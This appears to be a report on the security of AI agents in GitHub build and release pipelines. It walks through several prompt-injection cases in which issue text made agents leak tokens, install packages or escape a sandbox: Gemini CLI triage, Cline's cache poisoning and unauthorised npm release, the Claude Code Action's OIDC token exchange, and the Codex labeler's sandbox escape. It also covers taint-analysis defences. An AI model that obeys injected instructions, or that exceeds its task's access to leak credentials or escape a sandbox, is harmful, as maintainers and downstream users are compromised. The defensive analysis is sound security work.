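# Security of generative AI components in software build and deployment pipelines

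## What generative models do in a software pipeline and why that changes its security

A software pipeline is the automated sequence that tests, builds, releases and deploys software. For most of their history, pipelines ran only commands that a person had written beforehand. Since about 2023, developers have added steps that call a generative model, a system such as Claude, GPT or Gemini that produces text or code in response to text. These models sort bug reports, review proposed changes, write code and configuration, and help prepare releases. Many of them are agents, which can act through tools such as a shell, a file editor or the code repository's interface. The new steps run on the same kind of machine as the older ones and can often access the same keys, so whoever secures the pipeline now has to secure the model too.

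### From a proposed change to an installed package

Suppose someone outside a project finds a bug in its small JavaScript library, hosted on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. They can open an issue, which is a written report, or a pull request, which proposes a specific code change for a maintainer (one of the people who run the project) to accept.

Opening either one is an event, and a project can use workflows to automate responses to events. GitHub's documentation defines a workflow as a file in the repository that lists one or more jobs and the events that start them. Each job runs on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine, and consists of steps that run in order. A step either runs a script or calls an action, which is reusable code that someone else may have written. For our pull request, a typical workflow fetches the changed code, installs the packages the library depends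 on, and runs the tests.

The runner needs credentials (tokens or keys) to change a repository, publish a package or call a service. GitHub creates one, the GITHUB_TOKEN, at the start of every job. It works only in the repository that holds the workflow, and it expires when the job finishes, or after six hours at most on GitHub-hosted machines. A runner may also receive cloud credentials, package publishing tokens and keys for outside services, according to Microsoft, whose security researchers studied AI-driven workflows after seeing attempts to manipulate them in public repositories.

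Two kinds of stored file outlive the job. An artefact is something the job produced, such as a built program or a log, which people or later jobs can retrieve. A cache holds files that are slow to fetch or regenerate, such as downloaded dependencies, so that the next run can reuse them. A cache can also carry files from one workflow into another. According to GitHub's *Dependency caching*, access depends on the run's branch or tag, not on which workflow or job is running, and developers should treat restored files as untrusted input.

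Once a maintainer merges the change, it waits for the next release. npm is the main package registry for JavaScript, a store from which other people's computers download packages by name. In the example workflow in npm's documentation, a maintainer pushes a version tag, which starts a job that installs the dependencies, builds the library, runs the tests and publishes the result. Since July 2025, when GitHub (2025) announced the general availability of trusted publishing, npm can accept a package from one specified workflow using a short-lived credential, so the runner does not need to store a permanent publishing key. A user who then installs the library gets whatever the publishing job produced.

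### Where the models work, and what uses their output

In issue triage, the first stage, a model summarises new reports, labels them and passes them to the right people. Often a maintainer reads the result, but in other projects a script does. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a labelling workflow from the repository of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A model receives the title and body of a new issue and returns a list of labels, which a shell script in the next job applies without anyone checking them first.

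One model's output can also become another model's input. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) describes such a chain in the repository of Microsoft's .NET runtime. Every twelve hours, one agent investigates failing tests and files issues about them. A second agent reads those issues and opens draft pull requests with attempted repairs. Once a day, a third reviews the work of both, along with the maintainers' feedback, and proposes edits to the agents' instructions. Maintainers review the proposed changes after one model's diagnosis has already shaped another model's code.

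Generative models are most commonly used to review code changes. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that the company's own reviewing model accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site, and that over 12,000 organisations run it on every pull request. Its comments go to the people who decide whether to merge. In 29% of reviews it makes no comment, and a maintainer cannot tell from this whether the change is sound or the model missed something. In August, GitHub (2026) extended the full version of this review to pull requests opened by its own coding agent, so one model can now check another's work before anyone looks at it.

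Models also write much of what arrives for review. Citing GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests opened in September 2026, up from 17% in March. The figure covers only agents that GitHub could detect, and it counts first drafts, not lines of code. Generated code goes first to a compiler or interpreter, then to the test suite, then to a reviewer. The compiler will catch broken syntax but not a weakened password check.

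Generated configuration takes a different route because the pipeline itself reads it. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub (2026) moved to public preview in June, lets a developer describe a task in a text file, which a compiler turns into an ordinary workflow. The top of the file sets the triggers, permissions and tools, and the rest is prose for the agent. GitHub expects developers to have a coding agent write the file. One model may therefore draft another's instructions, permissions and tools. There is a good deal to check in such a file, since the prose part had a median length of 556.5 words across the 1,248 files that Khelifi and colleagues collected.

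There is less evidence about the later stages of the pipeline. Wang and colleagues list release assistance among the tasks that developers give to agents. A person can read release notes drafted by a model before they go out, but if the model also picks the version and pushes the tag, its output goes straight to a script, because the tag starts publication in a workflow like npm's example. In deployment and rollback (putting a version into service, or withdrawing it for an earlier one), a production system acts on the decision directly, and a mistake affects users immediately. *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (2026) describes several agents as nearly autonomous from reading an issue to deploying the fix, but the study measured whether 61,837 workflow runs succeeded after agents had opened pull requests, not how autonomous the agents were.

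GitHub tells developers not to replace build, test or release pipelines with its agentic workflows, and it requires a person to approve the merge of every pull request those workflows open. These are the rules for one product, though, and a developer can also call an agent from the command line inside an ordinary workflow. GitHub warns that this approach often gives the agent more permission than its task requires.

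### How widespread the practice is

Researchers have counted these workflows in different ways and got different numbers. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, report that a GitHub code search in September 2026 returned roughly 30,300 workflow files referring to the Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's Claude inside a workflow. About 2,200 files referred to OpenAI's equivalent and about 1,600 to Google's. Wang and colleagues had earlier collected 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories by searching for references to about a thousand AI-related actions. Of the 1,033 actions they could analyse, 160 ran agents, 572 used a language model but did not run agents, and 301 used no language model. The Claude Code Action accounted for 5,212 of the workflows. Growth probably explains part of the difference between 5,212 and 30,300, but the search method may explain part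 of it too, so the two figures should not be read as a growth rate.

Neither count gives a share of all projects. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) searched the workflow histories of about 196,000 active repositories with at least 300 commits (saved changes) each and found a named agent in 6,345 of them, or about 3%. By early October 2026, 4,598 still had one. Among repositories less than a year old, 7.9% had had one at some point. In the latest versions of the workflow files, 38.4% of the tasks were review, 34.4% triage and only 5.7% writing code, though these categories were inferred automatically and are presented as exploratory.

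In their data, the well-known actions accounted for 73.9% of newly agentic workflows in the second quarter of 2025 but 42.1% in the third quarter of 2026, as developers moved to command-line calls and GitHub Agentic Workflows. Someone auditing an organisation's repositories has to look for all three, because a search for the well-known actions alone would miss many agentic workflows.

### Agent, harness and prompt injection

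A model on its own only turns text into more text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, builds its prompt, runs its tool calls and enforces its permissions. The Claude Code Action is part of such a harness. Microsoft describes it as a wrapper that parses the event, fetches the issue or pull request, builds the prompt, connects the tools and then calls Anthropic's software development kit, which runs the model.

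Suppose a project uses an agent to label issues. The maintainers have instructed it to choose between "bug" and "question" and to post a one-line comment with its reason. An outsider reports that the date picker shows the wrong month, and adds a sentence asking whoever reads the report to end their reply with the word "pineapple". The harness copies the report below the maintainers' instruction and sends both to the model. The model returns two requests, one to add the label "bug" and one to post a comment. The harness checks that the agent is allowed to do both, then carries them out.

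If the comment ends in "pineapple", the outsider has carried out a prompt injection. They placed an instruction in text that the maintainers meant the model to treat as data, and the model followed it. The harness acted within its permissions and no harm resulted, but a prompt injection could do harm if the agent had a shell and access to valuable credentials. Wang and colleagues cite the coding tool Cline, where instructions in an issue enabled the unauthorised publication of a package.

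The model and the harness can fail separately. Isbarov and colleagues say that refusing an instruction in a pull request's description is model behaviour, while loading a file from the repository as the owner's guidance is harness behaviour. Since June 2026, for example, GitHub's reviewer has automatically read a file called AGENTS.md from the top level of the repository (GitHub, 2026). If a harness takes such a file from an outsider's proposed change, the model cannot tell that the owner did not write it, so switching to a better model does not fix the problem.

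### Three differences from an ordinary step

Ordinary pipeline steps are also vulnerable to injection. An issue title pasted carelessly into a shell script can become a command, but only if the attacker writes something the shell accepts as code. Programmers can reliably prevent this by passing the title as a value that the shell never parses. An attacker can influence a model through the meaning of the text, and no quoting rule marks where the data begin. Wang and colleagues therefore give no credit to a prompt that merely tells the model to ignore injected instructions, because that sentence is part of the same text the attacker is trying to influence. Maintainers can't always see the attack either. Microsoft found instructions inside an HTML comment in an issue, which browsers hide but the model receives as raw text.

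Models have become better at refusing malicious instructions. In tests by Isbarov and colleagues, none of the applicable attacks through the text of issues and pull requests succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4. This is progress, but the tests show only that those particular attacks failed, whereas correct shell quoting also protects against malicious titles that nobody has thought of yet.

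The second difference is that a model's output can vary on the same input. Ordinary steps can also vary, such as when a download changes, but an engineer can usually prevent this by pinning the version. Isbarov and colleagues ran each of their attacks five times. On GitHub, each attack gave the same result every time. On Hugging Face, one attempt to manipulate a review through the pull request's text succeeded once and failed four times, although nothing changed between runs. A single clean run of a model-driven step is therefore weaker evidence than a single clean run of a script.

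Finally, a generative component's behaviour can change with no commit in the repository. When a script starts to act differently, an engineer can usually find the cause in a change to its code or dependencies. GitHub reports that adopting a more advanced model for its code reviews raised the rate of positive feedback by 6% and the time per review by 16%. The customers' repositories would have contained no trace of the switch. The harness can change in the same way. From June, reviews began to draw on the AGENTS.md files that some projects already had, without any edits by those projects. Pinning an action to an exact commit is worth doing, but it fixes only the wrapper's code, because the model is on the provider's servers.

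### Three senses of attribution

Suppose the library's next release contains a line that no maintainer remembers writing. People trying to attribute it may be asking any of three questions, each of which needs its own answer: which component produced the line, what caused that component to produce it, or who is responsible for it reaching users.

npm's trusted publishing partly helps with the first. When a public repository publishes a public package this way, npm attaches a provenance record, a signed statement of where and how the package was built. The record can identify the workflow that built the release, but not whether a person or a model originally drafted the line.

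Isbarov and colleagues gave Claude a pull request containing a deliberately weakened security check, together with an instruction file that placed such checks outside the reviewer's scope. Claude let the flaw pass. When they ran the same review without the file, Claude flagged the flaw, so the researchers could attribute the miss to the file and not to a general inability to spot the flaw.

Responsibility depends on who had the authority and the duty to act, and experiments on the model cannot determine that. GitHub faced a similar but smaller problem with billing when its AI reviewer began to cover pull requests opened by bots. No licensed user had requested those reviews, so there was no account to attribute them to. GitHub now lets the organisation opt in and pay for them, but this does not settle who is responsible for a bad review.

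## Tracing untrusted text to the model and onward from its output

Securing a pipeline that uses a model starts with an inventory of every place where the pipeline calls a model. For each call, the inventory records all the untrusted text (text an outsider can write) that the model may read, and everything a tool, script or later job does with the model's output before a person looks at it. A serious flaw in one of Google's own repositories would have stood out in such an inventory.

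### The flaw in Google's repository

*PromptPwnd*, a December 2025 report by Daelman for the security company Aikido, described AI-driven workflows that put untrusted text into a prompt and gave the model privileged credentials and tools. Its main example was a workflow that triaged new issues in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent.

An inventory of that workflow would have listed one model call, to Google's run-gemini-cli action. The untrusted text was the title and body of the issue, which any GitHub user can write. The agent could comment on issues and edit them. It also had access to a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GITHUB_TOKEN that could change issues and pull requests.

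The workflow passed the issue's title and body as environment variables, which protected the shell but not the model. In a private copy with test credentials, Daelman opened an issue whose text posed as extra guidance from the project, and the agent copied its keys into the issue body. In a public repository, anyone could have read them. Nothing separated the issue text from the agent's instructions, and a tool meant for tidying issues could also publish secrets. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

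Aikido also says the pattern affects at least five Fortune 500 companies. This claim is harder to check because, according to CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you*, Aikido is withholding some of its evidence while it works with the affected companies. Aikido also has a commercial interest in the claim, since it sells a scanner for the problem.

### What belongs in the inventory

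Untrusted text can reach the model through titles, bodies, comments, reviews and discussions. It can also arrive in branch names and commit messages, which an outsider chooses when proposing a change. Some workflows paste the whole event record into a prompt, which includes many of these fields at once. Another route is through instruction files that the harness loads from an outsider's proposed change. Isbarov and colleagues call this configuration-file injection and found it to be the central structural failure in their tests. An agent can also fetch untrusted text itself. Daelman warns that Claude can leak a privileged token even when the workflow puts no outsider's text in the prompt, if Claude gathers that text with its own tools.

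The event that starts the workflow also matters. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* lists the events that an outsider can trigger. A workflow that runs on `pull_request` for a change from a fork (an outsider's copy of the repository) gets no secrets, but one that runs on `pull_request_target`, or on a new issue, comment or discussion, can get them.

### Sources, sinks and guards

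Searching more than a few workflows requires automation. The standard method is taint analysis. An analyst specifies the sources, where untrusted data enters a program, and the sinks, where it could do damage. A tool then marks the data at each source as tainted and follows it through the program to see whether it reaches a sink. A guard is a check that blocks the path from source to sink, such as a rule that only maintainers may start the workflow.

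Wang and colleagues built an analyser of this kind, TaintAWI, for workflows that call models. It turns each workflow into a graph. The nodes are values and the places where something runs, and the edges show where data or control can pass from one node to another. Below, τ(u) = ⊤ means node u is tainted, and u ⇝ v means data can flow from u to v. A is a single call to an AI action, Prompt(A) is the set of its prompt inputs, and Output(A) is the set of its outputs. Src is the set of sources.

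1. Text that an outsider controls starts out tainted: u ∈ Src → τ(u) = ⊤.
2. Taint follows the data: τ(u) = ⊤ and u ⇝ v → τ(v) = ⊤.
3. If taint reaches the prompt of an agent, report a prompt-to-agent flow: τ(u) = ⊤, u ∈ Prompt(A) and A is an agent → P2A.
4. If taint reaches the prompt of any model, the output of that call is tainted too: τ(u) = ⊤, u ∈ Prompt(A) and v ∈ Output(A) → τ(v) = ⊤.
5. If tainted output reaches a sensitive operation, report a prompt-to-script flow: τ(v) = ⊤, v ∈ Output(A), v ⇝ w and w ∈ Snk<sub>P2S</sub> → P2S.

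Snk<sub>P2S</sub> is the set of later operations that can change something, such as editing an issue or pushing code. In a prompt-to-agent flow, untrusted text can steer the agent's own tools. In a prompt-to-script flow, the model may have no tools at all, and the harm occurs when an ordinary script acts on the model's output. TaintAWI drops any flow that an effective guard blocks and reports the rest.

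Rule 4 assumes that untrusted text in a model's input can always determine its output. In ordinary taint analysis, data stay tainted because the program copies them from place to place. But a model can read a long issue and answer "bug" without copying any text, and the issue's author may still have determined that answer. The rule makes its assumption because no analyser can tell from a workflow file whether this will happen. This overstates the attacker's control over a model that resists injection, but it is the right assumption for an inventory and agrees with Wiz's advice to assume that an attacker who controls the input will succeed.

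When Wang and colleagues switched rule 4 off, TaintAWI found only 103 of their 496 confirmed cases, and no prompt-to-script flows.

### Both flows in the Codex issue labeler

The labelling workflow in OpenAI's Codex repository, introduced in the previous section, contains both flows. The workflow file, *Issue Labeler*, has two jobs. The first gives the model a prompt containing a list of 24 permitted labels, followed by the issue's number, title and body. This job's token can only read the repository. The second job applies the labels and has permission to change issues.

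The issue title and body are tainted under rule 1 because any GitHub user can open an issue. The workflow inserts them into the prompt, so the prompt is also tainted under rule 2. The prompt is passed to codex-action, which runs an agent, so rule 3 reports a prompt-to-agent flow.

Under rule 4, the agent's final message is also tainted. It leaves the first job as a job output and enters the second as an environment variable. A shell script in the second job extracts the labels and passes them to GitHub's command-line tool, which edits the issue. That edit is a sensitive operation, so rule 5 reports a prompt-to-script flow.

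Neither flow passes through a guard. According to OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, the `allow-users` and `allow-bots` settings restrict who can trigger the action, and by default only accounts with write access can. The labeler sets `allow-users` to an asterisk, which lets anyone trigger it. The workflow's own condition checks the repository and event type, but not the author.

An attacker could gain little from the prompt-to-script flow. The workflow checks that the output is a list of strings but not that they are among the 24 permitted labels, so an attacker could get an unsuitable label applied. That label would go on the attacker's own issue, because the issue number comes from GitHub's event record and not from the model. The potential gain from the prompt-to-agent flow is harder to bound, because it depends on what the agent can do on its runner and how well its sandbox contains it.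 *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, November 2026) showed that an injection in this labeler could lead to control over what OpenAI published to npm.

### What the search found

Wang and colleagues first used a language model to identify the relevant inputs and outputs of 1,033 actions from their documentation and metadata. They checked a random sample of 100 records by hand and agreed with 95.9% of the fields. Of the 1,033 actions, 453 accepted a prompt and 371 returned model-written output that a later step could use. Only 21 had a setting to control who could call them. Among the ten most widely used actions, only Anthropic's Claude Code Action and OpenAI's codex-action had one. With the others, workflow authors have to add this control themselves.

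TaintAWI found tainted flows in 881 of the 13,392 workflows, and effective guards blocked them in 362. In 306 of these, the only guard was the action's own setting. Only the other 56 had an effective check written into the workflow.

That left 519 reports. The researchers reviewed each one and judged 496 exploitable, a precision of 95.6%. Other people had already reported 153 of these, which remained unfixed, and the other 343 were new. The team prioritized 187 of the new cases, in repositories that showed signs of use, but 102 of those repositories had no private channel for reporting a vulnerability. By the time the paper appeared, maintainers had replied about 26 cases and accepted or fixed 24.

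Issue titles and bodies were a source in 86.5% of the confirmed cases. Prompt-to-script flows appeared in 84.5% and prompt-to-agent flows in 20.8%, with some workflows containing both. The prompt-to-script figure mostly reflects one action, so it does not show that scripts are the main danger wherever projects use models. GitHub's ai-inference accounts for 393 of the 496 cases, and because the researchers class it as a plain model call, none of those can be prompt-to-agent under rule 3. All of the other 103 cases contain a prompt-to-agent flow, and only 26 also contain a prompt-to-script flow, so for a team that runs coding agents, the agent's own tools are the first thing to check.

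Some of the 519 reports arose because projects had copied a vulnerable template. GitHub's official collection of starter workflows included one that summarised new issues and posted the summary as a comment. It pasted the model's answer straight into a shell command, so a quotation mark in the answer could end the intended text and make the shell run whatever followed. A prompt injection could therefore lead to script injection. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but the fix did not update existing copies, and 93 of the reports were for workflows that still used the old version.

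### How far to trust the numbers

Wang and colleagues compared TaintAWI with four other tools on the same workflows. Prompt Injection Scanner and Aikido's Opengrep rules look for risky patterns in workflow files. Argus and CodeQL are general taint analysers, so the researchers gave them TaintAWI's list of agent prompts.

| Tool | Alerts | Confirmed cases found (of 496) | Prompt-to-script cases found |
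|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection Scanner | 2,079 | 78 | 0 |
| Aikido's Opengrep rules | 1,658 | 73 | 0 |
| Argus | 831 | 66 | 0 |
| CodeQL | 1,486 | 76 | 0 |
| TaintAWI | 519 | 496 | 419 |

The bottom row looks better than it should because the 496 cases are the ones that TaintAWI itself reported, so it could not have missed any. The comparison also depends largely on rule 4, which the researchers did not add to Argus or CodeQL because it was their own contribution. On the 103 prompt-to-agent cases alone, the other tools found between 64% and 76%. Their larger weakness there was that each raised hundreds of alerts that matched no confirmed case.

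To look for cases that TaintAWI missed, the researchers sampled 400 alerts that only the other tools raised, 100 from each, and found 13 real vulnerabilities. If that rate held for all such alerts, TaintAWI would have missed between 65 and 190 cases, depending on how much the other tools' alerts overlap. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, and it excludes vulnerabilities that all five tools missed. The collection also excludes workflows that run agents only from the command line.

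A reviewer who calls a pipeline "exploitable" may have established only that an outsider's text reaches the model and that the model's output reaches a command. This doesn't show whether a particular model will obey the text. In the tests by Isbarov and colleagues, attacks through issue text failed against two recent models.

Even a successful attack may do little harm. One of the confirmed cases was in nnU-Net, an image segmentation program. MITRE's *CVE-2026-44246* (2026), the official vulnerability record, gives it a severity score of 7.2 out of 10, which counts as high. The score reflects that anyone can carry out the attack remotely without special access. But the record rates the effect on confidentiality and integrity as low, because the agent could only comment on the current issue and change its labels. Across all 496 cases, 78.8% involved a write to GitHub, which could mean anything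 from adding a label to changing other repository state. It is better to sort a long list of findings by what each output controls than by how easily an outsider can reach the model.

Other scanners have added some coverage since. In July, GitHub (2026) announced CodeQL 2.26.0, which added a query for untrusted values that reach a system prompt in JavaScript and TypeScript programs. The announcement listed no equivalent for workflow files. sisaku-security's *AI Action Prompt Injection Rule*, an open-source rule for workflows, detects untrusted text placed directly in a prompt field. Each covers only part of the inventory, so a clean result from either doesn't rule out problems in the rest.

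### Repairs

For prompt-to-script flows, Wang and colleagues recommend checking the model's output against a fixed list or a strict format before any script uses it. In the Codex labeler, the second job could compare each label with the 24 permitted ones. The worst an attacker could then do through the script is make it apply the wrong permitted label.

The check on the model's output has to cover every field. An official example workflow for Google's Gemini action validated the labels the model chose but not the issue numbers that came with them, so an issue containing a prompt injection could relabel somebody else's issue or pull request. Google has since fixed the workflow.

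The main fix for prompt-to-agent flows is to restrict who can start the agent. Wang and colleagues want actions to include such a restriction by default, and they advise workflow authors to add their own, such as a permission check or a label that only maintainers can apply. They also recommend giving the workflow as few permissions as possible. Such restrictions are difficult to use in public triage, which exists to handle reports from strangers. The Codex labeler can already start when someone applies a particular label. OpenAI could make that the only way to start it, but a maintainer would then have to look at each issue first.

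Guards can also be faulty. In nnU-Net, the list of permitted users included whoever had opened the issue, so it let everyone in. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026) found a subtler error in the Claude Code Action, whose permission check approved any account with a name ending in "[bot]". Anyone can create a GitHub App, whose account name has this ending, and use it to open an issue in a public repository. Anthropic fixed the error in January 2026, four days after the report. Until then, an analyser that relied on this check would have classed an exposed workflow as safe.

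Wang and colleagues also advise authors to put only the issue number in the prompt and let the agent fetch the text with a restricted command, but this protects less than it seems to. An outsider doesn't control the number, so the tainted flow disappears from the graph, but the agent still reads the text. One of the workflows that RyotaK attacked, in Anthropic's own Claude Code repository, worked this way, and the issue text hijacked the agent after the agent fetched it. GitHub's command for viewing an issue also accepts a web address, so a hijacked agent could send a secret to an attacker's server by including it in the address. Anthropic now wraps the command so that it accepts only a number. Passing the number keeps strangers' text out of the maintainers' instructions, but the inventory should still list the issue as text that the model reads.

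Many of the vulnerable workflows relied on a sentence in the prompt telling the model to ignore injected instructions. That may well make some attacks fail, but the issue still reaches the model, and an attacker whose first wording fails can try another in a new issue. A guard, unlike a prompt warning, is a condition that ordinary software evaluates, and nothing the attacker writes in the issue can change the result. For example, if the workflow admits only maintainers, a stranger's issue never reaches the agent.

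## How an injected instruction can reach a published release

A hijacked model can do whatever its tools and token allow, and the damage may spread beyond the job it runs in. An assessment of how far an attack could go should trace what the attacker gains at each step, including which other jobs read a file they can write and what a credential they can read unlocks, even at services outside GitHub. Each step crosses a boundary where a check should have stopped the attacker.

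Three attack chains that became public in 2026 each start with an issue that a stranger can open and lead towards control over software that other people install. Only the first is tied to a real unauthorised release.

### Cline's triage job and its nightly release

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with more than five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read and answered new issues. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) showed how a stranger could use that workflow to take over Cline's releases.

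Cline had configured the Claude Code Action so that any GitHub user could start the agent, and the workflow pasted the issue's title into the prompt. The agent also had access to a shell. Khan, a security researcher, wrote a title that looked like an error message and contained an instruction to install a helper package. In his copy of the repository, Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package on every attempt. An npm package can include a script that runs during installation, so an attacker's code would run before Claude could inspect it.

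The triage job's GitHub token could read the repository and edit issues but could not push code, and the only other secret the job could reach directly was an Anthropic API key. That access alone posed a modest risk, but the job ran on the repository's default branch, so it shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly releases.

### Cache poisoning

In cache poisoning, an attacker saves a malicious file in a cache so that a more privileged job later restores and runs it. At the time, any workflow on the default branch could write to the shared cache, even if caching appeared nowhere in its file. Someone reading Cline's triage workflow would have seen no link to the release job.

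Nobody can overwrite a cache entry, and the triage job's token could not delete one. However, GitHub deletes the least recently used entries once a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB. Until November 2025 it did this about once a day, but it now does it immediately. An attacker can therefore fill the cache with junk, force out the genuine entries and save malicious ones under the same names, all in a single run. Khan had already published a tool, Cacheract, that automates the process.

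Cline's nightly release job restored its dependencies from this cache at about 2 a.m. UTC. The job also held tokens for npm and for two stores that distribute editor extensions, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. A separate job published Cline's production releases without using the cache, but this gave little protection because the nightly tokens could also publish production releases. The extension stores tie a token to a publisher, not to a single extension, and Cline used the same npm package for nightly and production versions.

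GitHub has since closed much of this route. Under its *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a job on the default branch can read the cache but not write to it if someone other than a collaborator could have triggered the job. This restriction covers triage jobs like Cline's. Jobs that start on a push or a schedule can still write to the cache, so an attacker who gets into one can poison it. GitHub later added a setting, cache-mode, that lets developers restrict individual jobs further.

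### Unanswered reports and a token that stayed live

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He wrote to a Cline developer a week later, messaged the chief executive on 18 January and emailed again on 7 February. He received only a ticket number in reply. On 9 February he published his findings, and within 30 minutes Cline removed the workflow and began replacing its credentials.

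The next day someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to hold working npm and OpenVSX tokens for Cline. Khan passed this on, and on 11 February Cline told him that it had revoked every publishing token. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that staff had in fact deleted the wrong npm token. The exposed token was still active but did not appear on npm's management page for the organisation, so when staff checked that page they saw no active tokens. Trying to use the old token would have revealed the mistake, and Cline now requires staff to verify a rotation against the credential itself.

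At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The program was byte-for-byte identical to the previous release's, and the only change besides the version number was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Monitoring by the security company StepSecurity flagged the release after about 14 minutes, according to grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, but about eight hours passed before Cline published a clean version and revoked the right token.

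Cline had told Khan that production releases needed a maintainer's approval. That rule applied to workflows inside GitHub, but anyone holding the token could publish directly to npm.

Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports StepSecurity's figure of roughly 4,000 downloads. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* describes this as roughly 4,000 developer systems. The number of downloads is not the number of developer systems, because one machine can download a package several times and automated jobs download packages too.

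The added package was harmless, but an attacker could have used the same access to do far more damage. In May 2026, attackers compromised 42 TanStack packages. *The TanStack Supply Chain Attack* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that their malware spread to more than 170 other packages and stole credentials from runners and developers' machines.

After the release, Cline compared the npm packages published during the original exposure window with the source code, file by file. It also traced every extension release to an authorised workflow run. It found no other unauthorised versions. Cline has removed its AI triage workflows, stopped using caches in jobs that hold publishing credentials, and now publishes to npm with short-lived credentials.

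### What remains unproved about the attacker's route

Cline's audit accounts for the releases, but it can't show how the attacker got the token. Khan found signs that someone had poisoned the cache. Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly runs failed in a clean-up step that produced no output, a trace Cacheract leaves when something goes wrong. He calls the triage workflow the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. He also says the intruder may have been another researcher.

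Neither Khan nor Cline identifies an issue that carried the injection, and neither establishes that the anonymous emailer published version 2.3.0. Willison's *Clinejection* (2026) and Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) nevertheless treat the attack as an exploit of the flaw that Khan had reported. That is the most likely explanation, but the firm evidence shows only that the flaw existed, that the injection worked in Khan's copy, and that someone published with a token the flaw had exposed.

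### The Claude Code Action and workflow identity

Cline's release job had access to a stored npm token. In the second chain, the attacker targets a credential that is created only when a workflow requests it.

A workflow identity token is a short-lived statement, signed by GitHub, that identifies the workflow and repository requesting access. Another service can check the signature and issue a credential in return. npm's trusted publishing relies on the standard for this exchange, OpenID Connect (OIDC). The Claude Code Action also used OIDC. It sent its identity token to Anthropic's servers, which returned a token for the Claude GitHub App with permission to change the repository's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files.

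RyotaK found that an outsider could make the same exchange. The permission check failed first, because it approved any GitHub App. In one of its two modes, the action also checked that a person had triggered it, but the mode used for automated triage lacked this check.

The text of the attacker's issue imitated an error message, and Claude ran the commands in it as though recovering from a fault. The triage workflow had approved only one shell command, for listing labels. But Claude Code also allowed certain file-reading commands by default, and one of them could display the environment variables of the running process. These included the credentials that a workflow uses to request its identity token. Claude then copied the credentials into the issue with its tool for updating issues.

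The attacker could now request the identity token and exchange it for write access. Anthropic's servers could verify that GitHub had issued the token for the right workflow, but they could not detect that someone else was presenting it.

RyotaK used this method to make a test commit. A similar workflow ran in the Claude Code Action's own repository, so an attacker could also have changed the action's code. RyotaK writes that this would have compromised every repository using the action, though projects that pin it to an exact commit would not have picked up the change automatically.

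### How a weak workflow can open a strong one

RyotaK also described a route that needed no GitHub App. It combined two workflows, each of which could look safe enough by itself.

The weaker workflow was Anthropic's example for issue triage, which many projects had copied. Any GitHub user could start it, but its token could only read code and edit issues. In its documentation, Anthropic described letting any user start a workflow as risky, but gave a labelling workflow with a similarly limited token as an acceptable use. But the action also posted a summary of Claude's work on a public page, and an injected instruction could make Claude include the token in that summary.

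A project gets the stronger workflow by default when it sets up the action. This workflow responds when someone with write access mentions Claude, and it can request an identity token. An attacker would wait for a maintainer to open an issue mentioning Claude, then use the stolen token to edit the issue before Claude fetched it. The permission check would still pass because a maintainer had opened the issue, but Claude would read the attacker's text. The same token exchange would then give the attacker write access. The attacker would have little time, since the stolen token expires when its job finishes.

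A workflow's permission to edit issues is fairly harmless in a repository where only people read them, but it becomes much riskier once someone adds a second workflow that takes issues as instructions.

Anthropic stopped GitHub Apps from starting the action by default in January. Over the next few months, it turned off the public summary by default, made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger, and removed secrets from the environment of the processes that Claude Code starts. It rated the vulnerabilities 7.8 out of 10 for severity and paid RyotaK $4,800, including a bonus for bypassing the first fixes.

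Microsoft's researchers then found that removing secrets from those processes protected the shell but not Claude Code's file-reading tool, which ran inside the main process, where the secrets remained. Microsoft (2026) describes a lab test in which an injected instruction made Claude read the Anthropic API key and return it in a slightly altered form. Claude did not refuse, and GitHub's secret scanner did not recognise the altered key. Anthropic blocked access to the relevant files on 5 May, six days after Microsoft's report.

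### From the Codex issue labeler towards npm

The labeler in OpenAI's Codex repository also let any GitHub user start an agent, but it ran the agent in a Linux sandbox with limited access to files, other processes and the network. Worty and Madder, of the security company Depi, looked for a way to escape the sandbox. Antipov (2026) describes the whole chain in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, an article for the Russian news site SecurityLab.

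An issue containing injected instructions first made the agent run shell commands inside the sandbox. GitHub's runner software is built on .NET, which leaves debugging channels in the machine's temporary folder, and the sandbox did not block access to them. The researchers' code could use these channels to read the memory of the runner's processes. The agent's environment held no secrets, but the runner's memory contained the job's GITHUB_TOKEN and a second token that gives access to the cache.

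From there the chain resembles Cline's. An attacker would plant a malicious Python file in the cache for a more privileged build job, which would run the file during testing. They would then create a fake release of Codex and wait for a maintainer to delete it. The deletion would start the attacker's prepared workflow, which could obtain an identity token. npm would then accept the attacker's version of Codex through trusted publishing, so the attacker would not need to steal a stored npm token.

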